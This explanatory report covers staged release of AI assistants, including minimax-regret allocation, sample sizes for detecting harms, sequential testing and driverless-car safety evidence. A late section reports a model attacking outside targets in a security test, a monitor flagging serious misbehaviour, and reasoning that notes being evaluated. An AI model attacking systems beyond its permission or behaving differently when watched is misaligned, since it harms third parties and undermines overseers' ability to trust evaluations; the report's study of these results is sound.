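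Logarithms require positive numbers, so suppose that the old assistant is worth 10 units per user and the new one either 11 or 6. If the chance that the new one is worth 11 is 85 percent, Manski's formula gives it to 62.5 percent of users. At 80 percent or below, no users get it, and at 88 percent or above, all do. Concave welfare has little effect when the stakes are small compared with what people already have. For example, if the old assistant were worth 100 units and the new one 101 or 96, the release would be partial only between 80 and about 80.8 percent.

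In the original example, minimax regret gives a 20 percent release regardless of the probabilities. If the best and worst cases were equally likely, the new assistant would have an expected effect of −1.5 units per user, and the expected loss from releasing it to 2 million people would be 3 million units. A company that can defend those probabilities should not make that release. Minimax regret is meant for cases where a company has no defensible estimate of the probabilities.

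A company may be able to defend a range of probabilities but no single figure. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) describes a hybrid rule for this situation, which minimises the largest average regret over the range. In the example, a 20 percent release has a regret of 0.8 in both the best and the worst case, so its average regret is 0.8 whatever the probabilities. If the company considers only those two cases, the hybrid rule recommends a full release when the whole range for p lies above 80 percent and no release when it all lies below. When the range includes values on both sides of 80 percent, this rule also recommends a 20 percent release.

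Uncertainty about the size of an effect justifies a partial release only if the company also can't tell whether the probability of harm is above or below the level at which the release breaks even.

### Maximin

The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. Releasing the new assistant to a share δ of users lowers welfare by 4δ in the worst case, so the company keeps the old one for everyone. It would do the same if full release could lower welfare by at most 0.01 and raise it by as much as 1, while minimax regret would then release the new assistant to 99 percent of users. Manski calls maximin ultra-conservative for this reason.

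More data would not help a company that judges each option by its worst case, which is called the maximin rule. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that, in a broad class of problems with noisy data, a maximin decision-maker can do no better than keep the status quo, whatever the data show. Even if the new assistant does very well in a test, it could still be worse than the old one, because a bad system can produce a good result by chance. Under the maximin rule, releasing it after good results is therefore never better than not releasing it.

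The result depends on a condition that holds if the company knows how well the old system performs. When the performance of both systems is uncertain, maximin can favour the new one if its worst case is better. If either system could be arbitrarily bad, every choice typically has the same worst case, so maximin gives no guidance.

Pre-release reviews can come close to maximin. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) describes how high-stakes AI systems must often satisfy safety, legal and expert reviewers, each concerned with different risks. The process is deliberately conservative, and reviewers commonly compare the new system with the one in production. If each reviewer can block a release over any possible loss relative to the old system, a product with large expected benefits may never reach anyone.

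### Objections to minimax regret

The rule's main weakness is that someone has to choose L and U. If the serious harm in the example could affect at most 0.4 percent of users, the worst case would be −1 and the share would be 50 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, the share would be 20 percent, and with a limit of 2 percent, it would be 10 percent. The evidence available before a release may not show which limit is right.

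The recommended share of users depends only on the ends of the range of possible harm rates. A team could spend months showing that harm rates near 1 percent are very unlikely, but the share would not change unless the team ruled them out. Anyone who wanted a smaller release could argue for a more extreme worst case. If there were no limit to how bad the system could be, the share would fall to zero.

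*How Much to Experiment?* (2026) finds a similar problem in using minimax regret to choose the size of a trial. Without strong limits on how large the treatment effect can be, the rule gives no useful guidance, and in one case every possible sample size is equally good under it. Even with such limits, the recommended size can change considerably depending on which limits the researcher picks. Expected welfare also relies on judgement, but it gives extreme outcomes less weight the less likely they are.

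Another objection is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the company must release to everyone or nobody, and it considers a second, bolder assistant that would gain 7 units per user in the best case and lose 10 in the worst. Without the bolder assistant, the largest regret is 1 for keeping the old assistant and 4 for releasing the new one, so the company keeps the old one. With it, the highest possible gain in the best case rises to 7, and the largest regret becomes 7 for the old assistant, 6 for the new one and 10 for the bolder one. Adding the bolder assistant therefore leads the company to release the new one instead of keeping the old one, even though it rejects the bolder one.

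According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), critics have known since Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951 that removing one option can change how the rule ranks the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a small example in which a player is indifferent between three actions but prefers one of the remaining two when the third is removed. The maximin rule never changes its rankings in this way.

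Adding an option does not always cause this problem. Minimax regret satisfies a set of axioms by the economist Jörg Stoye. Under these axioms, if every scenario has an existing option that is at least as good as the new one, the new option cannot change the decision unless the decision-maker picks it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a related condition. The bolder assistant changed the ranking only because it was the best choice in one of the cases. A company can reduce the problem by listing, before it calculates anything, the releases it is able and willing to make, which is usually easier than agreeing on the worst case.

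Minimax regret also does not always favour a fractional allocation when there are more than two options. Manski gives an example with a third treatment whose average result always equals that of the best mixture of the other two. For the company, the third treatment could be a restricted version of the new assistant that changes welfare by +0.2 units per user in the best case and −0.8 in the worst. Giving it to everyone would have the same total effect as giving the full version to 20 percent of users, or giving the full version to 10 percent and the restricted version to 50 percent.

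Under this rule, limiting who gets a system is therefore as good as limiting what it can do, if the total effects are the same. OpenAI did the latter when it gave paying customers a version of GPT-6 Astra that refused advanced hacking tasks. The choice between the two would have to depend on other considerations, such as how reliably the restrictions work and whether it is fair to treat similar users differently.

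### Decisions after a test

The 20 percent figure assumes that the company knows only a range. If the company has test results, the recommendation depends on the kind of uncertainty that remains.

Manski considers an experiment that gives a new treatment to a random sample and records success or failure for each person. The only uncertainty left is sampling error. With linear welfare, the minimax regret rule gives the new treatment to nobody if the number of successes is below a threshold, and to everyone if it is above. The rule can give the treatment to only some people when the result is exactly at the threshold, but not otherwise.

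Even a small experiment can thus turn a fractional recommendation into an all-or-nothing one. Manski suggests that small experiments may be surprisingly valuable, or that minimax regret may extend less naturally to sample data than it seems to.

An identification problem can again justify a fractional allocation. In Montiel Olea and colleagues' main example, a government has trial results from other countries and assumes that the effect at home differs from the effect in the most similar country by at most a known amount. If that amount is less than about 1.25 times the standard error of the similar country's estimate (the typical size of its sampling error), the rule that minimizes maximum regret is all-or-nothing. Above that level, infinitely many rules minimize maximum regret.

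The rules can produce different release shares from the same data. Suppose a company tests its assistant in one country and estimates a gain of 0.3 units per user, with a standard error of 0.5. It believes the effect in the launch country could differ by up to 1 unit in either direction. The company would release to about 66 percent of users under one minimax regret rule and about 69 percent under another. If the estimated gain were 1 unit, it would release to everyone under the first rule and to about 95 percent under the second.

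Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the rule that gives 66 percent. Among the rules in a broad class that achieve the smallest maximum regret, this one gives a fractional allocation over the narrowest range of results. They favour it because policymakers may be reluctant to apply a policy to only part of a population. Under this rule, the company would release to everyone when the evidence is clearly good, to nobody when it is clearly bad, and to some users only when it falls in between.

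They also show that when the data leave open which policy is better, a common way of discarding bad rules fails. Normally, a statistician can reject a rule if another does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. Here, no rule can be rejected this way, however strange it is. The company therefore has to choose a principle such as minimax regret or expected welfare.

### Penalties for large or unequal regret

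When welfare is linear, a single trial result can decide whether everyone or no one gets a new treatment. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2024) gives the example of a trial with 100 successes and 99 failures, where a success counts as +1, a failure as −1 and the old treatment as zero. A planner who follows the average gives the new treatment to everyone, but would give it to no one if one of the successes had been a failure.

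One proposal is to average the square of the regret, so that a regret of 2 counts four times as much as a regret of 1. The resulting rule would treat 54 percent of people after 100 successes and 99 failures, and 46 percent after 99 successes and 100 failures. In a simulation with a single noisy observation of a treatment that works, a planner who used the ordinary average had about a 16 percent chance of the largest possible regret. Under the squared rule, the chance of a regret above 95 percent of that maximum was 1.4 percent, but the average regret was higher, at 0.21 instead of 0.16.

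Squared regret leads to a fractional allocation even for people willing to state probabilities. In the running example, the share of users is p/(p + 16(1 − p)), where p is again the chance of the best case. The manager who puts p at 90 percent would release to 36 percent of users instead of all of them, and the colleague who puts it at 70 percent would release to about 13 percent instead of none.

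The colleague's 13 percent release is harder to defend. The colleague expects the new assistant to make people worse off, but releases it anyway because withholding a good assistant would also cause regret. Someone who cares mainly about preventing harm has no reason to accept expected harm to avoid that regret.

If the company has only a range for the harm rate, with no probabilities or data, releasing to 20 percent of users minimizes the largest regret whether or not regret is squared.

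*Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) extends the squared rule to noisy data that only narrow the true effect to a range. The rule then always gives the system to some users but not all, and the share moves closer to one half as the range widens. This result assumes that the true effect could lie equally far above or below the value the data can reveal. In the running example, the worst loss is four times the best gain, so the result does not imply that a company should give a poorly understood system to half its users.

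A planner who knows the average effect on each group exactly may also prefer to treat only a fraction of people. In *Leave No One Undermined*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026) use results from a German mentoring programme that improved the job prospects of disadvantaged teenagers but worsened those of better-off ones. The overall average effect was positive, so a planner who cares only about the average and cannot select teenagers by background would mentor everyone. This would leave the better-off group with a regret of 0.22 on the study's scale and the disadvantaged group with none.

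A planner who squares each group's regret before averaging would mentor 88 percent, which changes the two regrets to 0.19 and 0.08 and raises the average from 0.12 to 0.14. A planner who cubes them would mentor 82 percent, which raises the average to 0.15. Both choices make the two groups' regrets more equal.

An AI company could face the same choice if its assistant helped most adults but harmed teenagers, and the company could not reliably identify the teenagers. Suppose that 80 percent of users gain 1 unit each and 20 percent lose 2. The average effect is a gain of 0.4, so linear welfare favours releasing the assistant to everyone, while squared regret favours releasing it to a random 50 percent of users. Each teenager in that half would still lose 2 units. If the company could tell the groups apart, it could release the assistant only to the users it helps, which would be better than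 releasing it to any random share.

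## How many users are needed to detect or rule out a harm?

How much a company learns from the first users depends on how many people it watches, for how long, and how reliably it notices harm. The best conditions for a staged release are that the first users are a random sample of all users and that one person's outcome does not depend on who else has the system. Even under these conditions, a small stage can miss serious harms.

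### When no harm appears

If each user independently has a chance p of suffering a severe harm during a stage, the chance that none of n users suffers it is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely such a clean result becomes. Statisticians usually rule out every value of p that would have made the clean result less than 5 percent likely. The highest value that remains solves this equation:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

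Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if the harm does not occur among n users, 3/n is an upper bound on the harm rate with 95 percent confidence.

In the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, the company gives its new assistant to 100,000 of its 10 million users, or 1 percent, and none of them suffers a severe harm. The upper bound on the harm rate is then 3 in 100,000, so a full release could still cause about 300 cases in a period of the same length. If the stage lasted a month, that would be about 3,600 cases a year. A single case among the 100,000 users would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 100,000.

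Whether the company can accept that bound depends on how bad each case is. Each user of the new assistant gains 1 unit a year and a user who is seriously harmed loses 500, so the assistant does more good than harm if it seriously harms fewer than 1 in 500 users a year. A year with no serious harms among 1,500 users would bound the rate below that level. If each harmed user lost 500,000 units, the company would need a year with no serious harms among 1.5 million users.

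The company may see a serious case even if the system is worth releasing. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the assistant would do more good than harm, but a group of 1,500 users would still have a 78 percent chance of at least one serious case. If one occurred, the company would need a larger group to show that the rate is below 1 in 500.

### When the harm already occurs

Many harms also happen under the old system, so the company has to compare two rates. Suppose that during the stage, 1.0 in 1,000 users of the old assistant lose money to bad financial advice, compared with 1.2 in 1,000 users of the new one. A full release would then cause 2,000 extra cases.

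If the company compares 100,000 users of the new assistant with 100,000 users of the old one, it should expect about 120 cases in one group and 100 in the other. Chance typically shifts the difference by about 15 cases, so a difference of 20 is weak evidence that the harm rates differ.

To plan a comparison, statisticians limit two kinds of error. They commonly accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the two systems are equally harmful, and ask for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The chance of detecting a real difference is called the power of the test. With rates p₁ and p₂, the number of users needed in each group is:

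n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000, the formula gives about 431,000 users in each group. With 100,000 in each group, the power is only about 27 percent, so a 1 percent stage would probably miss the rise. A stage of that size reaches 80 percent power only if the rate rises to about 1.44 per 1,000 or more.

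The company can give the new assistant to fewer users if it compares them with everyone who still has the old one. This removes almost all the chance variation from the old assistant's side of the comparison, so about 240,000 users of the new assistant, or 2.4 percent of the total, are enough.

A new kind of harm is much easier to notice. If the new assistant caused a harm that had never happened before, at a rate of 0.2 cases per 1,000 users, there would also be 2,000 cases at full release. But 15,000 users would be enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, provided that the company recognised it.

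### Harms that go unreported

Medical researchers have measured how often people fail to report harm. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review article, cites an estimate that health workers in the UK formally reported 10 percent or less of adverse drug reactions. Even very severe reactions often go unreported. In Canada, only 4 percent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme.

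If people report one severe harm in ten, and a stage with 100,000 users produces no reports, the upper bound is 3 in 100,000 for the rate of reported harm but 30 in 100,000 for the rate of actual harm. The full release could then cause about 3,000 cases instead of 300. At the Canadian reporting rate, it could cause 7,500.

Under-reporting also makes it harder to compare two systems because it leaves fewer cases to count. The table shows how many users the company would need in each group for 80 percent power, assuming 1.0 actual case per 1,000 users under the old assistant.

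| Actual cases per 1,000 with the new assistant | Extra cases at full release | Users per group if people report every case | Users per group if people report one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10,000 | 23,500 | 235,000 |
| 1.5 | 5,000 | 78,000 | 785,000 |
| 1.2 | 2,000 | 431,000 | 4.3 million |
| 1.1 | 1,000 | 1.6 million | 16.5 million |

With one case in ten reported, the company could not reliably detect the smallest of these rises even if it put all its users in the experiment.

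The company also has to know the reporting rate, which a larger stage that relies on the same reports would not reveal. It could instead ask a random sample of users directly whether they experienced the harm, then compare their answers with the reports it received. This costs more per user, but it would let the company estimate the reporting rate, at least for harms that users recognise and are willing to describe.

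Misclassifying cases can also distort the comparison. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) explain in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that random mistakes in classifying harms usually make a real difference look smaller if they are equally common in both groups. When one group gets closer attention than the other, the comparison can instead show a harm that does not exist. For example, a company may find more bad advice from its new assistant than from the old one only because it read the new assistant's conversations more carefully.

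### Checking the results every day

The 5 percent limit on false alarms applies to a single test at a sample size chosen in advance. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who run online experiments frequently watch the results as they arrive and stop early, a habit called peeking. Each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. If the new system is no more harmful than the old one, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5 to about 19 percent, and twenty looks raise it to about 25 percent.

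*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates an experiment in which the true effect was zero. The researchers ran a test after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while tests designed for repeated checks kept the false positive rate below 5 percent.

Peeking can also produce false reassurance. A team eager to launch may stop the test on the first day the new assistant looks harmless, even if it looked worse the day before.

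A group sequential test solves this by fixing the number of looks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each one. With ten evenly spaced looks, limiting the chance of a false alarm to about 1 percent per look keeps the overall chance at 5 percent. Perini and colleagues adapt this approach to online platforms. They point out that standard thresholds are calculated as if each day's new data were independent, but platform data is strongly correlated from one day to the next.

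Other tests allow a company to check the results whenever it likes. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed such tests for online experiments. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that Adobe built into a commercial testing service.

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes Uber's version. Each time the system checks the data, it divides their probability if the new feature changes a measure, such as the crash rate, by their probability if the feature has no effect. The first probability is an average over a range of possible changes. The ratio starts at 1, and if the feature has no effect, its expected value stays at 1, like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and cannot go into debt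 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The system can therefore raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20 and keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5 percent, however often it checks.

This freedom reduces precision. The margin of error in Zhao and colleagues' formula is at least about 3.0 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single planned test. A company would need at least 2.4 times as many users to get an equally narrow margin.

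Zhao and colleagues also found that a sequential test still raises too many false alarms if it treats every session as independent. One person may use an app twenty times a week, and those sessions resemble each other. The researchers split users at random into two groups that got the same product, then checked a week of real data every hour, 168 times. When their estimate of chance variation accounted for repeated use by the same person, false alarms fell below 5 percent.

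All these methods limit false alarms, but a company watching for severe harm may worry more about missing it. If the company can pause a rollout for a day to investigate without much disruption, it can reasonably accept a false-alarm rate well above 5 percent.

### Delayed harms and proxy measures

Some harms take longer to appear than the stage lasts. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) gives the example of a memory leak, in which a program keeps taking up memory without releasing it. The device works normally until the memory runs out, and then the program fails. Several existing sequential tests assume that a flaw multiplies the risk of failure by the same factor at all times, which is wrong for a flaw with no visible effect at first. The researchers developed a sequential test for such flaws and applied it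 to a real canary test, in which half the devices got the new software.

A company cannot always make up for a short stage by adding users. Watching 100,000 people for a month gives as much exposure as watching about 8,300 people for a year, and the two are equally informative if the harm is as likely in the first month as in any other. But if a harm, such as the loss of a skill, takes six months of daily use to develop, the month-long stage gives no information about it.

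Gradual expansion can hide this problem. If the company adds 100,000 users at the start of each month, it has 600,000 after six months, but only the first 100,000 have used the assistant for the whole period. For a harm that takes six months to appear, the rule of three applies to only those 100,000 users.

Measuring a proxy for the harm can give an earlier answer. Suppose that 50 in 1,000 users of the old assistant receive dangerous medical advice at least once during the stage, and 60 in 1,000 users of the new one do. Because the proxy is so common, the company needs only about 8,200 users in each group to detect that difference. It then has to assume how often bad advice leads to injury. If users follow the new assistant's advice more often, perhaps because it sounds more confident, injuries would rise by more than a fifth. A proxy can also mislead, as the ratings did when they favoured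 the GPT-4o update that was later withdrawn.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses how to monitor systems whose true outcomes are known only after a delay. It describes methods that test only for changes that worsen performance, so that a company does not make a costly intervention over a harmless change, such as users asking about new topics.

### Averages that hide severe losses

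Suppose the new assistant in the running example seriously harms 0.3 percent of its users each year. The average effect is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 units per user, so the company should not release the assistant. But a trial of 500 users would have a 22 percent chance of including no serious cases. If it included none, every user would appear to gain 1 unit, and adding more users would not correct the estimate unless one of them was harmed. Companies therefore need to count serious cases separately from average satisfaction.

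An average can also hide a group that bears most of the harm, so Hammad and colleagues recommend checking whether a drug's risk differs between groups, such as men and women. Suppose 1 percent of the company's users have an eating disorder. A stage of 100,000 randomly chosen users would include about 1,000 of them. If none of the 1,000 suffers severe harm, the rate among people with eating disorders could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which is 100 times the bound for users as a whole. The company could include more of these users in the stage to get a better estimate, but that would also expose more of the people most likely to be hurt.

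### Driverless cars

Road deaths and injuries are easier to count than most harms from a chatbot, and governments have decades of figures for human drivers. Driverless cars therefore show how much evidence a company needs when the harm is clear but rare.

Kalra and Paddock made the standard calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016). In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three again, with miles in place of users. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

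If deaths do occur, the company needs far more miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human drivers' death rate. Showing that the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, with 80 percent power, would take about 11 billion miles. If they were only 5 percent safer, showing that would take 215 billion miles.

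Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testing for them takes far fewer miles. A company would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its self-driving cars injured people no more often than human drivers did. To show an injury rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, it would need 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone, and suggested pilot studies as a step between testing and widespread use.

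Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation ten years earlier. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, it reports a 95 percent reduction, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

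These differences are too large to be due to chance. However, Waymo says it still has too few miles to test deaths separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. One or two deaths would be consistent with a car that is either much safer than human drivers or no safer.

Waymo compared its driverless cars with human drivers using police records from the counties where it operates, rather than assigning trips at random. It gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raised the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and cannot adjust for the time of day. Waymo did the analysis itself,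 but has published the data so that others can repeat it.

The 271 million miles also combine many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo says splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for each. It approves new versions through separate safety tests, then uses the crash record to check whether that process works. AI companies face the same shortage of data for each version when they replace a model every few months.

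### Forecasting rare model behaviour

Unlike a car company, which has to drive each mile, an AI developer can run its model thousands of times before any user has it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such runs to estimate risks too rare to appear in a normal test.

An ordinary test records only whether the model gave a bad reply to each prompt. The researchers instead estimated the probability of a bad reply, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. Small probabilities add up when many people use a model. If each of a million prompts has a one in a million chance of producing dangerous instructions, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

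Much of the risk comes from the few most dangerous prompts, and a larger set of prompts is likely to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest probability of a bad reply for any prompt in a set, −log p shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous of 100 prompts produces a bad reply once in a million attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of p goes from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. Another tenfold increase in prompts would bring it to about −2.7, a probability of 0.2 percent, and the next to about −1.8, or 1.7 percent. The researchers estimate this trend from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

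They tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. Some errors were very large, and the average across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50.

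For safety, the worst forecasting error is to underestimate the risk. The method did so 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word, such as the name of an ingredient. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts were right about when the most dangerous prompt would work in more than half of attempts.

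The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. This may be reasonable for ordinary use, since a developer can take test prompts from past conversations or an early stage of release. It is much less reasonable for attackers, who change their prompts when one fails. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the original test. A popular model answers billions of requests a day, so forecasting a day of use from 1,000 prompts would mean extending the trend at least a thousand times further.

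A developer could use the same method during a staged release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability seen so far and forecasting how much longer the release can continue at low risk. This would give the developer some warning before the first bad reply, whereas the rule of three only gives a bound after a period without bad replies.

### What a test with no failures can show

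OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several tests in which nothing went wrong. On 9 September, six days after publishing it, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning applies even when the sample is large, because a model that behaves well in one kind of test may behave badly in another.

Astra, for example, never attacked nearby systems in OpenAI's own cyberattack test, but the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in a different simulation, with hard security problems and what looked like accidental internet access. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute does not yet know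 how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was simulated affected these results.

OpenAI also ran Astra on 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor flagged 34 of them for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none of Astra's tasks for the most severe kind, in which the model pursues a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, the rate of the most severe kind could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks. This bound applies only to tasks like those of OpenAI's employees and to behaviour that the monitor can recognise.

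Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found no false data labels in 20,000 runs of the model Astra whose prompts explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 on the rate of false labelling in such runs. But Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about Astra, partly because the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. If Astra behaves differently when it suspects a test, another 20,000 runs of the same kind would lower the bound without showing how the model treats real users.

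## How should the percentage change as evidence arrives?

A company that can revise its decision can recalculate the percentage whenever it gets new evidence. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application to Drug Approval*, calls this the adaptive minimax-regret rule. At each stage, the company finds the best and worst cases the evidence still allows and puts them into the one-shot formula, which divides the largest possible gain by the sum of the largest possible gain and the largest possible loss.

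### Narrowing the range

Manski illustrates the rule with a school district that could add a summer programme before high school. The outcome is the number of grades a student completes in the next four years, which averages 2.7 under the existing curriculum. The district knows nothing about the programme's effect, so the average with the programme could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The formula gives (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0) = 0.325, so 32.5 percent of the first group of students attend.

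A year later, 90 percent of those students have completed a grade. Their four-year average must now be between 0.9, if nobody completes another grade, and 3.9, if everyone completes the three remaining grades. For the next group of students, the share rises to (3.9 − 2.7)/(3.9 − 0.9), or 40 percent.

| Years of results | Students who completed a grade that year | Possible four-year average | Share of next group in the programme |
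|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 3.1 | 100% |

The range narrows because time passes. Enrolling more students in the first year would not have revealed their fourth-year results any sooner.

In the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, early evidence might rule out any rate of serious harm above 0.4 percent a year. The worst case would then improve from −4 to −1, and the share of users who get the new assistant would rise from 20 to 50 percent.

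Evidence of harm lowers the best case instead. If the evidence proves that at least 0.1 percent of users suffer a serious harm each year, the best case falls from +1 to +0.5. With the worst case still at −4, the share of users who get the new assistant falls to 11 percent. At a proven rate of 0.2 percent, the new assistant can at best equal the old one, so the share falls to zero.

The share can also fall after good news. In another of Manski's examples, patients with a life-threatening disease live an average of 3.5 of the next five years under the standard treatment, and 20 percent die in the first year. Only 10 percent of those on a new treatment die in the first year, yet the share of patients given it falls from 30 to 28 percent. Those deaths mean that not everyone can survive for five years, which lowers the best case. The survivors raise the worst case, but not by enough to offset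 this. The rule includes no assumptions about later years, so the halving of first-year deaths relative to the standard treatment doesn't affect the share. The share then rises to 35, 50, 98 and 100 percent.

In a third example, 74 percent of patients with a chronic disease receive an expensive treatment in year 12. None receive it in year 18, when the evidence finally shows that its benefits do not justify its cost. The rule limits regret given what is known at the time, but it can still expand use of an inferior treatment for years.

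Each of Manski's groups consists of new people, so lowering the share for the next group takes nothing away from the previous one. A company's users are mostly the same from one stage to the next, so lowering the share from 20 to 11 percent would take the new assistant away from about 900,000 people who may have come to rely on it.

Manski argues that the rule does not sacrifice early groups for later ones, since each gets the allocation that minimises its own largest regret. He concedes that a series of such decisions need not minimise the largest regret over the whole period. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) adds that the rule maximises learning over time. However, his 2007 model ignores sampling error, so any positive share reveals as much as any other, and learning alone would not favour giving a system to 20 percent of users over 1 percent.

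### Uber's limit on each step

Software companies have built rules based instead on how many users can get the new version without risking too large a loss. Zhao and colleagues, whose alarm for worsening measures appeared in the previous section, also designed three ways to decide the size of the next stage at Uber.

The simplest schedule is a fixed timetable, such as 1, 5, 20, 50 and 100 percent on successive days, which continues unless the alarm sounds. Under a power-based schedule, each stage includes enough users to detect a deterioration of a given size, up to a set maximum. Under a risk-based schedule, the company sets a loss C that it wants to avoid, such as 1,000 users failing to book a trip, and the probability R of exceeding C that it will accept.

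The risk-based schedule starts from an assumption about the new version's average effect per user and updates it with the results so far. If the updated estimate follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the largest total number of users who can have the new version is:

N = C/(z × s − m)

If R is 10 percent, z is 1.28. A company that expects no effect on average (m = 0) but is uncertain by 0.05 trips per user (s = 0.05) can then expose 1,000/(1.28 × 0.05), or about 15,600 users. More data reduces s and allows a larger stage, but a bad early result makes m negative and requires a smaller one. If z × s is no larger than m, the new version looks good enough that the formula sets no limit.

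The system subtracts the users it has already exposed and divides the remainder by the number it expects in the next stage to get the share for that stage. The share cannot fall unless the company withdraws the feature, and the automated ramp stops at 50 percent. The printed formula would make 50 percent a minimum, apparently because two functions were swapped. Moving from 50 to 100 percent requires enough data to detect a deterioration of a size the company chose in advance.

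Zhao and colleagues tested the schedules on a week of real Uber data. They split users at random into two groups that had received the same product, then worsened one group's results by an average of 5 percent to imitate a harmful feature. They ran this test 200 times, and ran another 200 tests without altering either group's results. The risk limit R was 10 percent.

| Schedule | Average hours to detect the harmful feature | Average hours to release the harmless one fully | Harmful tests that exceeded the loss limit |
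|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 1, 5, 20, 50% | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Fixed: 1, 10, 20, 50% | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based schedule was faster than the slower timetable and exceeded the limit equally often. In a second test with simulated data, it exceeded the limit in about 10 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 9 percent for the other schedules. Its advantage is therefore speed, because it uses the risk the company has allowed, while a cautious timetable may leave some unused. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a fixed timetable, which is easier to understand and safe enough for most business features.

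The 10 percent limit applies to each step separately, so the chance of exceeding the loss limit at some point in a rollout with several steps can be higher than 10 percent.

### A harm budget for the whole release

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) sets one budget for all the stages together. The company chooses the largest total loss it is willing to risk and a tolerance, which is the probability it will accept of exceeding that loss. Exceeding the loss is called ruin, as in the mathematics of gambling.

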